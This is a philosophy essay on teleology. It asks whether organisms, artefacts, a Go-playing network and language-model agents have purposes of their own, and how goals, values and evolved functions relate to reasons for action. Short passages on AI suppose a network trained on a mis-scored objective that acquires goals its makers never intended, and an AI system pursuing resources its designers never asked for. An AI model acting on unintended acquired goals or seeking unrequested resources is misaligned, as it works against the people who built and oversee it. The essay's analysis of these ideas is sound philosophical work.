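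Nahas objects to any attempt to understand organisms on the model of artefacts. On his account, we say what an artefact's part or process is for by saying how it contributes to an agent's goal. Artefacts can therefore have purposes only if there are already agents with goals, so it would be circular to explain agents' goals by treating agents as artefacts. Hammers do seem to depend on agents for their purposes in this way. The objection is less damaging to Dennett, who doesn't think there are any original purposes to explain.

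The robot remains a problem for the sharp line even if human purposes aren't derived. People have purposes of their own, although the process that produced them had none. It would be odd if a robot with the same abilities and capacity for self-repair lacked purposes of its own just because its maker had wanted something from it. Nicholson's concession about the engineered cell avoids this result by making the system's present organisation matter more than its origin.

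### What each account concludes about a Go network

A neural network can learn the board game Go by playing against itself. The network consists of many simple calculating units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. The weights start out random, so the network plays badly at first. After each batch of games, a training program adjusts the weights to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. When the engineers stop the training, they save the weights in a file.

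| Account | What decides the matter | Verdict on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | What helped its ancestors to reproduce | It has no such ancestors, so it has no function of this kind |
| Differential retention, applied to training | Why training kept these weights | Its connections are for winning, as the training program scored it |
| Self-maintenance | Whether playing keeps the network in existence | It has no purpose of its own, because people maintain it |
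| Behaviour | Whether it adjusts its moves to reach an outcome | Winning is its goal |
| Compression | Whether an objective shortens its description | It is for winning, relative to what the observer already knows |

The conclusion based on retention needs the most defence. In Garson's example, one connection in a brain outlasts another, but in a trained network most connections survive and only their strengths change. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes training as making small changes to the weights and checking whether they would improve the score. The changes that would help are kept. But the program often calculates which change would help without trying the alternatives, so the successful weights may never have had any rivals to outlast. Someone who thinks selection requires real competition can reasonably say that training isn't selection.

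If training does count, a network's purpose can differ from what its makers wanted. Suppose the scoring program mistakenly counts certain lost positions as wins. Training will then favour weights that steer the game towards those positions. Reaching one is a malfunction by the engineers' intentions, but on the retention account it is part of what those weights are for. Nobody wanted this purpose, so it doesn't seem to come from any other agent's purposes, and it arguably has a better claim to be original than the purpose of winning.

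Fred Dretske thought that learning could make this kind of difference for meaning. He told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality (its own capacity to represent things), but couldn't have it when it was first made. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp boundary between the period when learning fixes what a state means and the period when the state can be mistaken. In animals, any such boundary looks arbitrary. The Go network has one because the engineers stop changing its weights, but this wouldn't help with a system that kept learning while in use.

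Playing Go does nothing to build or repair the network's computer, so on the self-maintenance account, winning seems not to be the network's own purpose. But a company may pay for the electricity and repairs *because* the network wins, and then winning does help to keep the network in existence, as the murmur did for the heart that a doctor repaired. One can reply as before that the company's staff aren't among the things the network produces, but the verdict then depends on treating the network and the company as separate systems.

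*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes a case in which neither history nor behaviour settles the question. The animats are simulated creatures that move left or right to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each has a brain of at most eight on-off elements. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced animats with perfect scores. In six of the 13, some of the brain's elements fed back to one another, while in the other seven, signals passed only one way.

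All 13 kinds of animat evolved under the same rule and did the task equally well, but Albantakis argues that only a brain with feedback contains a single entity, distinct from its surroundings, for which a goal could mean something. She relies on integrated information theory, which measures how much a system's parts constrain one another beyond what they would if the system were divided. A network that passes signals only forwards scores zero, so a Go network of that kind would also fail her test.

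Her example usefully separates what a system does from whether it is a single thing that could have a purpose. The positive claim is weaker, partly because it relies on integrated information theory, which is controversial. In the simplest brain with feedback, the supposed entity is just two elements that affect each other's states. Neither repairs the other, so they don't have closure of constraints. Albantakis presents integration as a requirement for having goals of one's own, but a system could presumably be integrated and still have no such goals.

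### Imposed ends, and three other places to look

Fourie (2025) concludes in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that advanced AI systems have only imposed ends. Unlike Aristotle's acorn, a bed has no principle of change of its own. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it breaks, somebody has to repair it. Fourie thinks AI systems are like the bed, although far more complicated. Their materials have natures of their own, since silicon conducts electricity whatever anyone wants, but their ends come from design, training and use. Different people may impose conflicting ends on the same system. For example, its trainers might reward one result while the company that runs it wants another.

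Imposed ends can lead to behaviour that nobody planned. Aristotle called something *hypothetically necessary* if a given end requires it. A bed, for example, has to be stable and roughly flat for people to sleep on it, though nothing in the nature of wood requires it to be flat. Fourie argues that an AI system's imposed end can similarly require resources that its designers never told it to acquire. He doesn't regard this as a malfunction, or as evidence that the system has ends of its own.

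Fourie's comparison fits the finished Go network better than a system that keeps adjusting its own weights. A system that does this would contain a source of change that affects it as a network and not just as silicon. Fourie could reply that engineers wrote the rule for making the adjustments. But Aristotle's test is about where the source of change is, and an acorn's source of change also came from something else, an oak. Fourie would therefore need to explain why it matters that the system's source of change came from engineers.

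Cappelen and Dever leave the source of an AI system's purpose open. They want to explain how a system's output can apply a property to something, as when a bank's program classes a loan applicant as high risk. Their suggestion is that a state does this partly because of what it is for, so they need to say where that purpose comes from. They list three possibilities without choosing between them:

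- The purpose comes from the designers' intentions.
- It is whatever promotes the system's own survival, or the nearest equivalent to survival for such a system.
- It belongs to the people and the system together.

These can give quite different answers. Suppose a company sells the Go network as a practice partner. Its designers built it to win, but it might last longer on the market if it sometimes let customers beat it. The purpose of the player and the network together might be to improve the player's game. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing whichever kind of purpose would give interpreters the most knowledge. This is a sensible rule for reading a system's outputs, but it makes the purpose depend on interpretation, so it can't show that the system has an intrinsic purpose.

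### A claim of self-maintaining purpose

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) goes much further than Fourie would allow. It claims that AI agents built on language models can have a "synthetic teleology", in which they generate and maintain their own purposes. The proposal rests on a rule for updating goals:

*G*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*G*ₜ, *S*ₜ, Δ, *E*ₜ)

*G*ₜ is the agent's goal at time *t*, *S*ₜ is its information about its situation, and Δ is the difference between the intended and actual results. *E*ₜ is the constraints, such as safety rules and time limits, and *f* is the function that produces the next goal. In the paper's example, an agent's goal is to survey research on AI agents in finance. It finds few papers, so it changes its goal to a survey of AI agents in general, with a section on finance.

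The agent has changed what it is trying to produce, and perhaps nobody specified the new topic in advance. But a research assistant who broadened a topic for the same reason would still be doing the work her supervisor assigned. The user supplied the original goal, other people set the constraints, and engineers built the system that updates the goal. Nothing in the example suggests that the new goal serves the agent.

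The equation is also too general to identify a purpose of the system's own. A heating controller could satisfy it by lowering its target temperature whenever the household was about to exceed its budget. The paper acknowledges that its mechanism isn't equivalent to biological viability. The agent maintains consistency between its goals, its information and its results, and it could lose that consistency completely without ceasing to exist. The paper therefore describes flexible goals but doesn't show that the agent maintains itself in Nicholson's sense. Better evidence would be a system that kept its own hardware working and changed its goals when they threatened its ability to do so.

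### Which disagreements are about facts?

Many disagreements about particular systems are factual. An engineer can find out whether a system repairs its own parts, whether it still reaches an outcome after she blocks the usual route, and what its training actually rewarded. Biologists may eventually find out whether they can build a cell that maintains itself.

Other disagreements are mostly about words. Petersen and Kumar can agree on everything the hammer does, who uses it and why, and still disagree about whether to call its usefulness as a doorstop a "function". Similarly, people who know exactly how a training program changes the weights may disagree about whether to call the process "selection". They can avoid the dispute by saying which sense of the word they mean.

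Nicholson and Dennett can both accept that organisms repair themselves and torpedoes don't. Nicholson thinks self-repair gives an organism ends and standards of its own, while Dennett thinks there are no facts about purposes beyond the best interpretation. An experiment probably couldn't settle this disagreement, but it isn't just about words, because the answer affects whether destroying a self-repairing robot would harm the robot or only its owner.

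## When do an agent's goals and values depart from its telos?

Even when an organism clearly has a purpose, an observer can know what its behaviour is for without knowing what the behaviour aims at. In Larry Wright's example, plankton track light as they rise and sink each day, but tracking light isn't the movement's selected-effect function. According to Okasha, the leading hypothesis about the benefit is that the movement keeps plankton away from predators.

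Wright thought a function could be either something that normally accompanies the goal or something that the goal leads to. Okasha doubts the second possibility. If selection favoured a behaviour because achieving its goal brought a benefit, then it also favoured the behaviour for achieving the goal. Finding food, for example, is as much a function of foraging as nourishment is. The clearest cases of a goal that isn't also a function are therefore those where the goal and the benefit merely tend to occur together.

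### Beetles and beer bottles

This arrangement works only while the goal and the benefit keep occurring together. In an *evolutionary trap*, a change in the environment has separated the two, so a response that used to help an animal now harms it.

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz came across a trap of this kind in Dongara, Western Australia. Male jewel beetles fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, according to Crew in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. The females are larger and can't fly. Gwynne and Rentz found a male trying to mate with a stubby, a short brown beer bottle, and then three more stubbies, two with males on them. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that they then placed four bottles on open ground, where flying males could see them. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles.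 Six males mounted bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed them. The researchers also saw one male cling to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that males are attracted by the colour of the glass and by reflections from small bumps on its surface, which resemble reflections from the pits on a beetle. Six beetles are enough to show that males court bottles, but not how many do or which feature attracts them. Offering males smooth brown bottles and bumpy bottles of another colour would help separate the effects of colour and reflections.

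Whether these males have made a mistake depends on how one describes their goal, as with the frog that leaps at a pellet. They have failed if the goal is to mate with a female, but if it is to mount something large, brown and shiny, they have succeeded, even though the behaviour has not served its function. The males stayed on the bottle instead of trying elsewhere, which gives some support to the second description. But a male that was after a female might also stay if he could not detect his error.

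### Telling a represented goal from a habit

Making an outcome unattractive, as in Dickinson's test, can show whether an animal acts on a mental representation of its goal. A habit should continue even after the outcome becomes unattractive, because it is triggered by the situation rather than by the prospect of the reward.

Adams and Dickinson carried out this test on rats in 1981. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the design:

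1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived free, whatever the rats did.
2. The experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind.
3. The experimenters put the lever back but delivered no more pellets.

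Rats that had turned against the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats that had turned against the free ones. They seem to have combined two things they already knew, that pressing brought a certain pellet and that they no longer liked it. Illness in general can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a food. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it now brought something disgusting.

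In a 1985 passage quoted in the philosopher Butterfill's lecture slides, Dickinson concluded that knowledge of the relation between action and goal controls this behaviour. But the rats continued some pressing whichever pellet they had turned against. Dickinson and Adams suspected that this remaining pressing was habitual, so even a single rat's presses may have different explanations.

Later work found that a food can lose its value for one action and keep it for another. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half learned to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half learned the reverse. In a single session with sugar water as the reward, the groups averaged between 5.5 and 6.9 responses a minute on each action. Immediately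 afterwards, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water.

The next day, with no reward available, the rats that had immediately become ill performed the second action less often than the others (*F*(1, 14) = 11.9), but the groups did not detectably differ in the first action (*F* < 1). In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight away, and half then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less often than rats that had tasted only plain water. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions further from the reward depend on a value that the rat has to learn by experience. A rat's aversion to a food that made it ill is presumably for avoiding poison, but the rat may keep taking the first step towards getting that food until it tastes it again.

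The reward schedule used in training also affects whether an action becomes a habit. On a *ratio* schedule, every press has the same chance of producing a pellet, while on an *interval* schedule, a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, much as a flower takes time to refill with nectar. The early attempts to show an effect of devaluation used interval schedules, and all of them failed. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules, matching them first for the chance that a press would produce a pellet and then for the rate at which pellets arrived. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on ratio schedules.

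Perez and Dickinson explain this by how closely a rat's rate of pressing predicts its rate of reward. If *B* is the number of presses per minute and *Y* the number of pellets per minute, then:

- On a ratio schedule, *Y* = *nB*.
- On an interval schedule, *Y* is roughly *B* / (*tB* + *a*).

Here *n* is the chance that a press earns a pellet, *t* is the average interval, and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose a rat goes from 10 presses a minute to 20. If *n* is 0.1, its pellets double from 1 a minute to 2. If *t* is one minute and *a* is 1, they rise only from about 0.91 a minute to 0.95. The rat on the interval schedule has little evidence that pressing makes a difference, so it learns little about what pressing leads to.

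Having a choice can prevent this. Rats on interval schedules remained sensitive to devaluation if they had trained with two levers that earned different foods. Butterfill describes a similar finding by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson in children aged three and four, who performed actions to see video clips. Children who had trained with both actions available avoided the one that led to a clip they had grown tired of, while those who had trained with one action at a time chose the two equally often. Dickinson's explanation is that a child who constantly performs the only available action never finds out what happens when she doesn't perform it.

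Dickinson also requires that a goal-directed animal be able to learn that a reward has started to depend on a different action. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on simple wants and beliefs without being able to work out new causal relations.

### Adaptations instead of fitness

A rat that presses a lever for sugar may represent the sugar, but the experiment gives no evidence that it represents descendants. Biologists still find it convenient to speak as if animals pursued reproductive success. They may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they *want* the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha points out that the bee doesn't literally want this, because its nervous system is too simple. The "goal" is really the behaviour's evolutionary function.

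Many writers say that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is an evolved trait or response that helped ancestors reproduce. The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* applies this idea to people.

Contraception is the usual human example. For most of human history, sex often led to children, so a desire for sex helped people to reproduce whether or not they also wanted children. Contraception removes most of that effect but leaves the desire unchanged. If people were trying to have as many descendants as possible, those who could easily support more children would rarely use contraception to avoid having any.

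Contraception is an imperfect example, because it can also help parents to space births and look after the children they have. Couples who want no children at all are better evidence. A male beetle may be unable to tell a bottle from a female, and more information might keep it away from the bottle. But these couples already know that they won't conceive, and they want it that way, so more information wouldn't change their minds.

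This gap exists because selection acts on the results of behaviour in the environments where that behaviour occurs. Suppose some male beetles pursued females and others pursued anything large, brown and shiny. Before people left bottles lying about, both kinds of male might have courted the same objects and had equally many offspring. Selection would then have favoured neither. So a selection criterion does not fix the goals of the agents that selection produces. Selection tends to remove goals that led to worse results by that criterion, but only in the circumstances where it took place. The same is true of training a Go network.

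This gap might close if bottles stayed on the ground for long enough, because males that ignored them would probably leave more offspring. Goals and functions are most likely to differ when the environment changes faster than selection can respond.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha thinks that even when an animal doesn't represent fitness, biologists would lose something by only listing what each of its traits is for, without mentioning a goal of the whole animal. Treating the animal as an agent whose goal is fitness assumes that its traits evolved because they contributed to that one end, a condition he calls *unity of purpose*. In a person, unity of purpose requires that her goals be largely consistent with one another and that her actions tend to further them. If she fell too far short of this, nobody could say what she was trying to achieve.

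Conflict among genes can break this unity. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have a variant X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying the Y chromosome. Normally, about half of a male's sperm carry his X and half carry his Y. In these males, far fewer sperm survive, and all of the survivors carry the variant X. The trait evolved because it benefits the chromosome, though it doesn't benefit the fly. Most of the fly's other traits, such as its mating behaviour, promote its own reproduction, so its unity of purpose breaks down only partly.

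Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't carry it. Such a gene could spread, although selection would favor other genes that suppress it. A biologist could explain the killing by the gene's success, but not by anything the mouse was trying to achieve, because the killing would leave her with fewer surviving offspring.

Parasites can cause a similar conflict. A liver fluke needs to enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. When a fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. By day the ant forages as usual, so it behaves as if it had two incompatible goals.

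Such conflicts are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. For example, cell division normally gives both copies of a chromosome an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm. Okasha therefore thinks that describing an animal as an agent captures a real pattern that a list of functions would miss.

Unity of purpose also matters for deriving an organism's telos from the functions of its parts. On Neander's definition, killing sperm has no function in the fly, because it didn't contribute to the fitness of the fly's ancestors. Millikan's broader definition might give it one, since the genes exist because earlier copies did the same thing. But that function wouldn't serve any end of the fly's. If an organism's telos is the end that its parts were selected to serve together, then how fully it has one depends on how well it suppresses internal conflict.

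### Values adopted after the fact

People can also ask which of their goals are worth having. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, asks how evolution could have produced creatures with fairly coherent aims when it had no way to build a concept such as "inclusive genetic fitness" directly into their brains. He calls his proposal the *Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos* hypothesis, or FIAT. The process is a cycle:

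1. Built-in responses produce behaviour. Newborns turn away from pain, get hungry, and look at faces more than at scrambled faces.
2. The person reads a coherent aim into this behaviour, adopts it, and pursues it more consistently than before.
3. Her new behaviour gives her more to interpret, and may lead her to adopt further aims.

The purpose is fictitious because the original behaviour may not have come from any single aim. Someone who has always avoided injury, illness, hunger and getting lost might conclude that she wants to avoid death, which is like an extreme version of them all. In this case the process partly recovers what the built-in responses were for, and her value is closer to her evolutionary telos than any one of the responses was. But the process could also lead away from that telos. Someone who reflects on her desire for sex and company may conclude that she wants love,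 and feel no need for descendants.

People may also adopt aims that they infer from the behaviour of others. tsvibt borrows an example from Jordan Peterson, in which a mother stops her toddler from touching a glass sculpture. The child learns that the sculpture matters more to her mother than her exploring does, and may come to value it herself.

Some evidence fits the hypothesis. In one study, people who had been asked earlier to display a small sign were much more likely to agree to a large, ugly one with a similar message. They may have inferred from agreeing to the small sign that they cared about the cause. Other evidence conflicts with the hypothesis, since people who have done something good sometimes treat it as permission to do something bad. FIAT doesn't yet predict when each effect will occur.

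This is part of a more serious weakness. As tsvibt acknowledges, the hypothesis has no rule for how people choose among possible interpretations. Infants take a special interest in snakes without clearly fearing them, while perhaps 40 per cent of adults say they are afraid of them. FIAT could explain the fear by supposing that people notice their interest and decide that snakes must be dangerous. But they might just as well have decided that snakes were good to eat. Infants are also especially interested in faces, which people don't generally grow up to fear. Without a rule for choosing, FIAT can explain almost any value after the fact.

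tsvibt does offer a way to distinguish FIAT from *signalling*, in which people act as if they held a value in order to impress others. Both lead us to expect good behaviour in public. FIAT strongly predicts that it will continue in private, while signalling predicts this only weakly, because people may worry about being found out.

An experimenter could also borrow an idea from the work on rats and test whether people have adopted an aim or just a way of acting. She could get them to take a small step towards some cause, then see whether they later help it in private by quite different means. If they did, that would support FIAT over a simple tendency to repeat past actions. She could also pay some of them to take the first step. They would then have an obvious alternative explanation of their behaviour, so they should be less likely to adopt the aim. It would count against FIAT if people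 helped only in public, only by the means they had used before, or just as much when they had been paid.

Some of the alternatives may be compatible with FIAT. tsvibt compares this to a soap bubble, which can be described as "wanting" a small surface or as obeying the laws of pressure and surface tension. Similarly, a narrow bias towards finishing what one has started might be one of the ways evolution produced FIAT-like behaviour.

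### What a value needs in order to have effects

Adopting a value doesn't guarantee that it will affect what a person does. tsvibt (2023), in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, asks what a mind must contain for any of its elements to determine the mind's ultimate effects on the world. He divides the answer into three parts:

- The *telopheme* specifies the goal. A utility function does this in an idealised agent.
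- The *telophore* is the smallest set of other elements that makes the telopheme effective. Without it, a utility function would be just an inscription on a box.
- The *telotect* is everything that produces the other two, including any evolution or learning.

The rats trained on interval schedules show why the telophore matters. After they had turned against the pellets, they pressed the lever just as much as before, apparently because they hadn't learned to connect it with the pellets. Similarly, an engineer who changed what an agent valued might see no change in its behavior if nothing linked the new value to the agent's actions.

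tsvibt puts biological evolution in the telotect and mostly outside the telophore. Once a mind has a stable goal, it would want the same thing even if it had come about in some other way. This separates present goals from a telos that depends on selection, since Swampman could want exactly what Davidson wants.

The three parts are harder to separate in people. tsvibt thinks humans don't have a telopheme, at least not yet. He also came to doubt the distinction after a commenter asked about values such as democracy and freedom. Someone who values deciding things democratically cares about how decisions are made, so the process that puts her values into effect is also part of what she values. Even a taste for blueberries involves more than a label, because the person needs eyes, hands or something similar to connect the label with the fruit. These examples undermine the idea of a separate component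 that holds the goal, but we can still ask what makes a value effective without assuming there is one.

### How telos, goal and value can be related

*The Purpose of Purpose* proposes a simpler account, in which a purpose is the target of a feedback process and desires may be manifestations of it. For example, someone might want cake while her purpose is to stay alive. But constant light is a feedback target for plankton without being the purpose of their movement. Keeping the three terms separate allows for at least four relations between them.

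| Relation | Case | End that selection favoured | Goal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | A mother feeds her hungry baby | Raising offspring | Getting the baby fed | The baby's welfare |
| Proxy | Plankton follow the light | Probably avoiding predators | Constant light | None |
| Conflict | A couple who want no children use contraception | Having offspring | Sex without pregnancy | A life without children |
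| Absence | Swampman looks for a coffee shop | None, because he has no ancestors | Reaching the coffee shop | Whatever Davidson values |

A goal that serves as a proxy for an agent's telos can come to conflict with it even if the agent doesn't change. Mounting large, shiny brown objects presumably served male beetles well until bottles fitting that description appeared in their environment. An agent can also lack values or a single telos. Plankton have a goal but no values that they could endorse on reflection, and the fly with the sperm-killing chromosome has no single end that all its traits serve.

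The table follows the selection account. If a telos came from self-maintenance instead, some entries would change. Swampman would have a telos. Pregnancy is physically demanding and sometimes dangerous, so a woman who avoids it may be serving her own continued existence, and her goal could then coincide with her telos instead of conflicting with it. Whether she has any reason to care which account is right is a separate question.

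## Does a telos give an agent reasons to act?

A woman who doesn't want children may learn that natural selection shaped her body and many of her desires toward having them. She has learned something about her origins, but she can still ask why it should affect what she does. To answer her, a defender of telos has to show that a fact about what she is for gives her a reason to act. This step is easy to miss because English uses "should" and "supposed to" both for what a thing is for and for what someone has reason to do.

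### Three senses of "supposed to"

In the dialogue by johnswentworth and colleagues, Wentworth warns against saying that a heart "should" pump. In the teleological sense, he says, the COVID-19 spike protein "should" sneak into cells, but in the moral sense COVID-19 should just die out. A reader's comment on the dialogue distinguishes three uses of "should", which belong to an engineer, a strategist and a preacher:

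- **Proper working (the engineer):** the spike protein is supposed to get the virus into a cell.
- **Prediction (the strategist):** the protein should still work after a certain mutation, so a virologist expects it to.
- **Demand (the preacher):** people should stop the virus from spreading.

Suppose a vaccinated man's antibodies cover the protein before it reaches a cell. The protein has failed to do what it is supposed to do in the engineer's sense, but it has behaved as his doctor predicted, and nobody has reason to regret the failure. Petersen suggests that "supposed to" may be the better phrase for functions, because it sets a standard and is ethically neutral.

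The preacher's sense covers demands addressed to someone who can act for reasons, whether or not the demands are moral. Telling a smoker that he should look after his lungs is one example. Some philosophers think that certain purposes do create reasons, either because of the kind of living thing an agent is or because of what acting involves.

### From a good oak to a good person

The oldest version is Aristotle's function argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, summarises his claim that finding the human good requires identifying the human function. The argument runs roughly as follows:

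1. If a thing has a characteristic activity, a good thing of that kind does it well. A good flute player, for example, plays the flute well.
2. Human beings have a characteristic activity too. It can't be growth, which plants share, or perception, which other animals share, so it must be rational activity.
3. Doing this well means doing it with virtue.
4. The human good is therefore "activity of the rational part of the soul on the basis of virtue", in the translation by Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, over a complete life.

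The Greek word translated here as "function" is *ergon*, which can also mean work or achievement, so Aristotle doesn't need to claim that a person is useful for something, as a hammer is. Nicholson, who denies that whole organisms have functions, could accept that they have characteristic activities.

A more serious problem is that "good" seems to change its meaning between step 1, which is about being a good example of a kind, and step 4, which is about what is good *for* a person. For example, a good guard dog may have a miserable life.

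The philosopher Philippa Foot, who defended a modern version of the argument in *Natural Goodness* (2001), tried to close this gap. In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), published as *The Grammar of Goodness*, she considers someone who had enabled the murderers Frederick and Rosemary West to go on enjoying their crimes. She thinks nobody would say that this person had benefited the Wests. If she is right, the idea of what is good for people already excludes evil pursuits. But people might refuse to call this a benefit because they are thinking of the victims, in which case their refusal would be weak evidence about what was good for the Wests.

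Foot's argument starts from plants and animals, and builds on the work of her former student Michael Thompson. Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, points out that cell division is reproduction in a bacterium, but part of growth and self-maintenance in a condor or a human being. An observer therefore needs some idea of a living thing's *life form*, the kind of living thing it is, to describe what is happening in it. People describe life forms in sentences such as "cats have four legs" and "humans have 32 teeth". These sentences describe how things go for that kind of creature, and they provide a standard for judging individuals. They don't have to be true of every individual, or even of most. Foot says very few people have 32 teeth.

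Not every departure from the description is a defect. A peacock without its bright tail would be defective because it couldn't attract a mate. Foot thinks a blue tit without its small patch of blue would only be unusual, because as far as she knows the patch has no such role in the bird's life.

Foot then applies the same standard to the will. Deer need speed and owls need good night vision. People can know that alcohol is harming them and can control their desire for it, so they need temperance. They also need to rely on one another's promises, which is part of why they need justice. On this view, a vice is a natural defect in how someone responds to reasons. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot*, vices differ from other natural defects because people are responsible for their ideas about how to act. A greedy man, for example, can answer criticism of his greed.

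### Natural traits that do harm

Some traits are natural for a species but bad for the individual. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, because her barbed sting stays in its skin. Foot's standard allows for such traits because it doesn't depend on the individual's welfare. As Levy (2009) explains, there is something wrong with a honeybee that doesn't dance or a wolf that lets the rest of the pack do the work, even if neither suffers from it. But this independence from welfare makes Foot's account of reasons harder to defend. If being a good bee can require dying for the hive, being a good human being might also require great sacrifice, and a person could ask why she should be one.

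Some natural traits harm others. Male elephant seals, the example behind the title of *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle* (2012), fight over groups of females and sometimes crush pups in the process. A male too gentle to fight would probably leave no offspring, so he seems defective as an elephant seal. If evolution also favoured humans who were hostile to strangers, that hostility would seem to be a human virtue. Moosavi discusses two influential lines of evolutionary objection to views like Foot's in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*.

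Defenders reply that such objections confuse a life form with a history of selection. To describe a life form is to describe what living well is for that kind of creature, and nobody can deduce this from which traits helped its ancestors spread their genes. For human beings, the description has to include practical reason, the ability to think about what to do. A man who feels hostile to strangers can ask whether they deserve it, which a seal can't do. So hostility could be common among people, and even have a selected-effect function, without being part of a good human life. Similarly, in *Natural Goodness* Foot counts being unable to reproduce as a defect in a human being, but she doesn't think this makes it defective to choose not to have children.

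The reply needs another way to find out what the human life form requires. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, argues against "an exaggerated empiricism" about such knowledge. In a passage Ometto quotes, he suggests that people may know some of the norms of their life form in a practical way, much as they know what they are intentionally doing. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson goes further, arguing that human beings' general practice of treating justice as a reason is part of what makes it a reason for them. He accepts that their confidence in it must, at a certain level, be groundless.

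This protects Foot's view from the elephant seal example, but it also means nobody could derive human values from a neutral description of human nature, because describing human nature already relies on those values. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* who thinks the strong should take more than their share, could also claim to know from the inside what human life requires. Thompson replies that Foot can argue from appearances, since people routinely call choices good or bad without asking about the chooser's other aims. That is some evidence against Callicles, but he could answer that most people are mistaken.

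### Why a defective person should care

An unjust person may not see why he should change, even if Foot is right that he is a defective human being. Voorhoeve asked her about the "cool calculating man" from her earlier work, who doesn't care about morality and never will. Foot replied that the man fails to recognise a reason. She had once believed that reasons depend on desires, but her friend Warren Quinn helped change her mind by asking why practical rationality should matter so much if despicable acts could be rational. Foot concluded that a theory of rationality has to pass the test of morality, rather than the other way round.

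Foot also has an argument for people who don't accept this. Suppose a young man starts smoking and says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in 20 years. He may be consistent, but Foot thinks he is being silly, and that it is hard to deny that prudence is part of rationality. If he has a reason to protect his future health whether or not he cares about it, then reasons don't always depend on what a person cares about. And since human beings need both prudence and justice, it is then hard to explain why only prudence should be part of rationality.

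This argument works against anyone who accepts prudence and rejects justice without explaining the difference. But one could reply that the smoker himself will get the cancer, while injustice mostly harms other people. Voorhoeve similarly says that a person's future desires are still connected to his own projects in a way that goodness may not be. The calculating man could also agree that human beings generally need justice, but say that he does very well by leaving it to others.

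When Voorhoeve objected that Foot's view sounded like preaching, Foot agreed that it was and said there is good preaching and bad preaching. She was therefore using "should" as a preacher does, and not only reporting that the calculating man's will fails to work as human wills are supposed to.

### An aim in action itself

Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman look for the relevant purpose in action rather than in a species. Enoch (2011) in *Shmagency revisited* describes their work as a major influence on *constitutivism*, a family of views that try to ground norms in what is constitutive of action. A feature is constitutive of an activity if nothing could count as that activity without it. For example, trying to checkmate an opponent is constitutive of playing chess. If action as such has an aim, everyone who acts has that aim, and the standards that follow from it apply to the calculating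 man whatever else he wants.

Korsgaard and Velleman disagree about what this aim is. For Velleman it is roughly self-understanding, so a person who acts is trying to do what would make sense to her. For Korsgaard it is self-constitution. A person makes herself into a single agent, and not just a collection of competing impulses, by acting on principles. Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, sets out Korsgaard's argument from action to morality in five steps:

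1. Anyone who acts takes her freely chosen end to be good, meaning worth choosing.
2. She can't think that the end was already good in itself, so she must think that her choosing it made it good.
3. She is therefore committed to thinking that her own choices make their ends good.
4. If her choices do this, so do other people's.
5. She is therefore committed to treating everyone's choices as making their ends good.

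In Fyfe's example, a well-off IT worker called Mike visits a barber who is close to bankruptcy. Mike notices firefighting souvenirs around the shop and gets a free haircut by pretending to be a fireman. According to the argument, he is inconsistent because he treats his own choices as worthy of respect while using a lie to bypass the barber's choices.

Fyfe thinks step 4 is the most problematic. Without it, he says, the argument ends in something like Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism, in which people must value their own free choices but not necessarily anyone else's. His doubt seems justified, because Mike could say that his choice makes the haircut worth having *for him*, while the barber's choices make other things worth having for the barber. That is selfish but not obviously inconsistent. Step 2 is also doubtful, since many people think relieving pain is worthwhile whether or not anybody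 chooses to do it.

### Agents and shmagents

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raised an objection that would apply even if every step of such an argument worked. The rules of chess require bishops to move diagonally, but nobody has to follow them without a reason to play chess. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. When told that his movements therefore aren't actions, he replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." The constitutivist seems to need to give him a reason to be an agent. This reason can't come from the aim of agency, so reasons would have to come from somewhere else.

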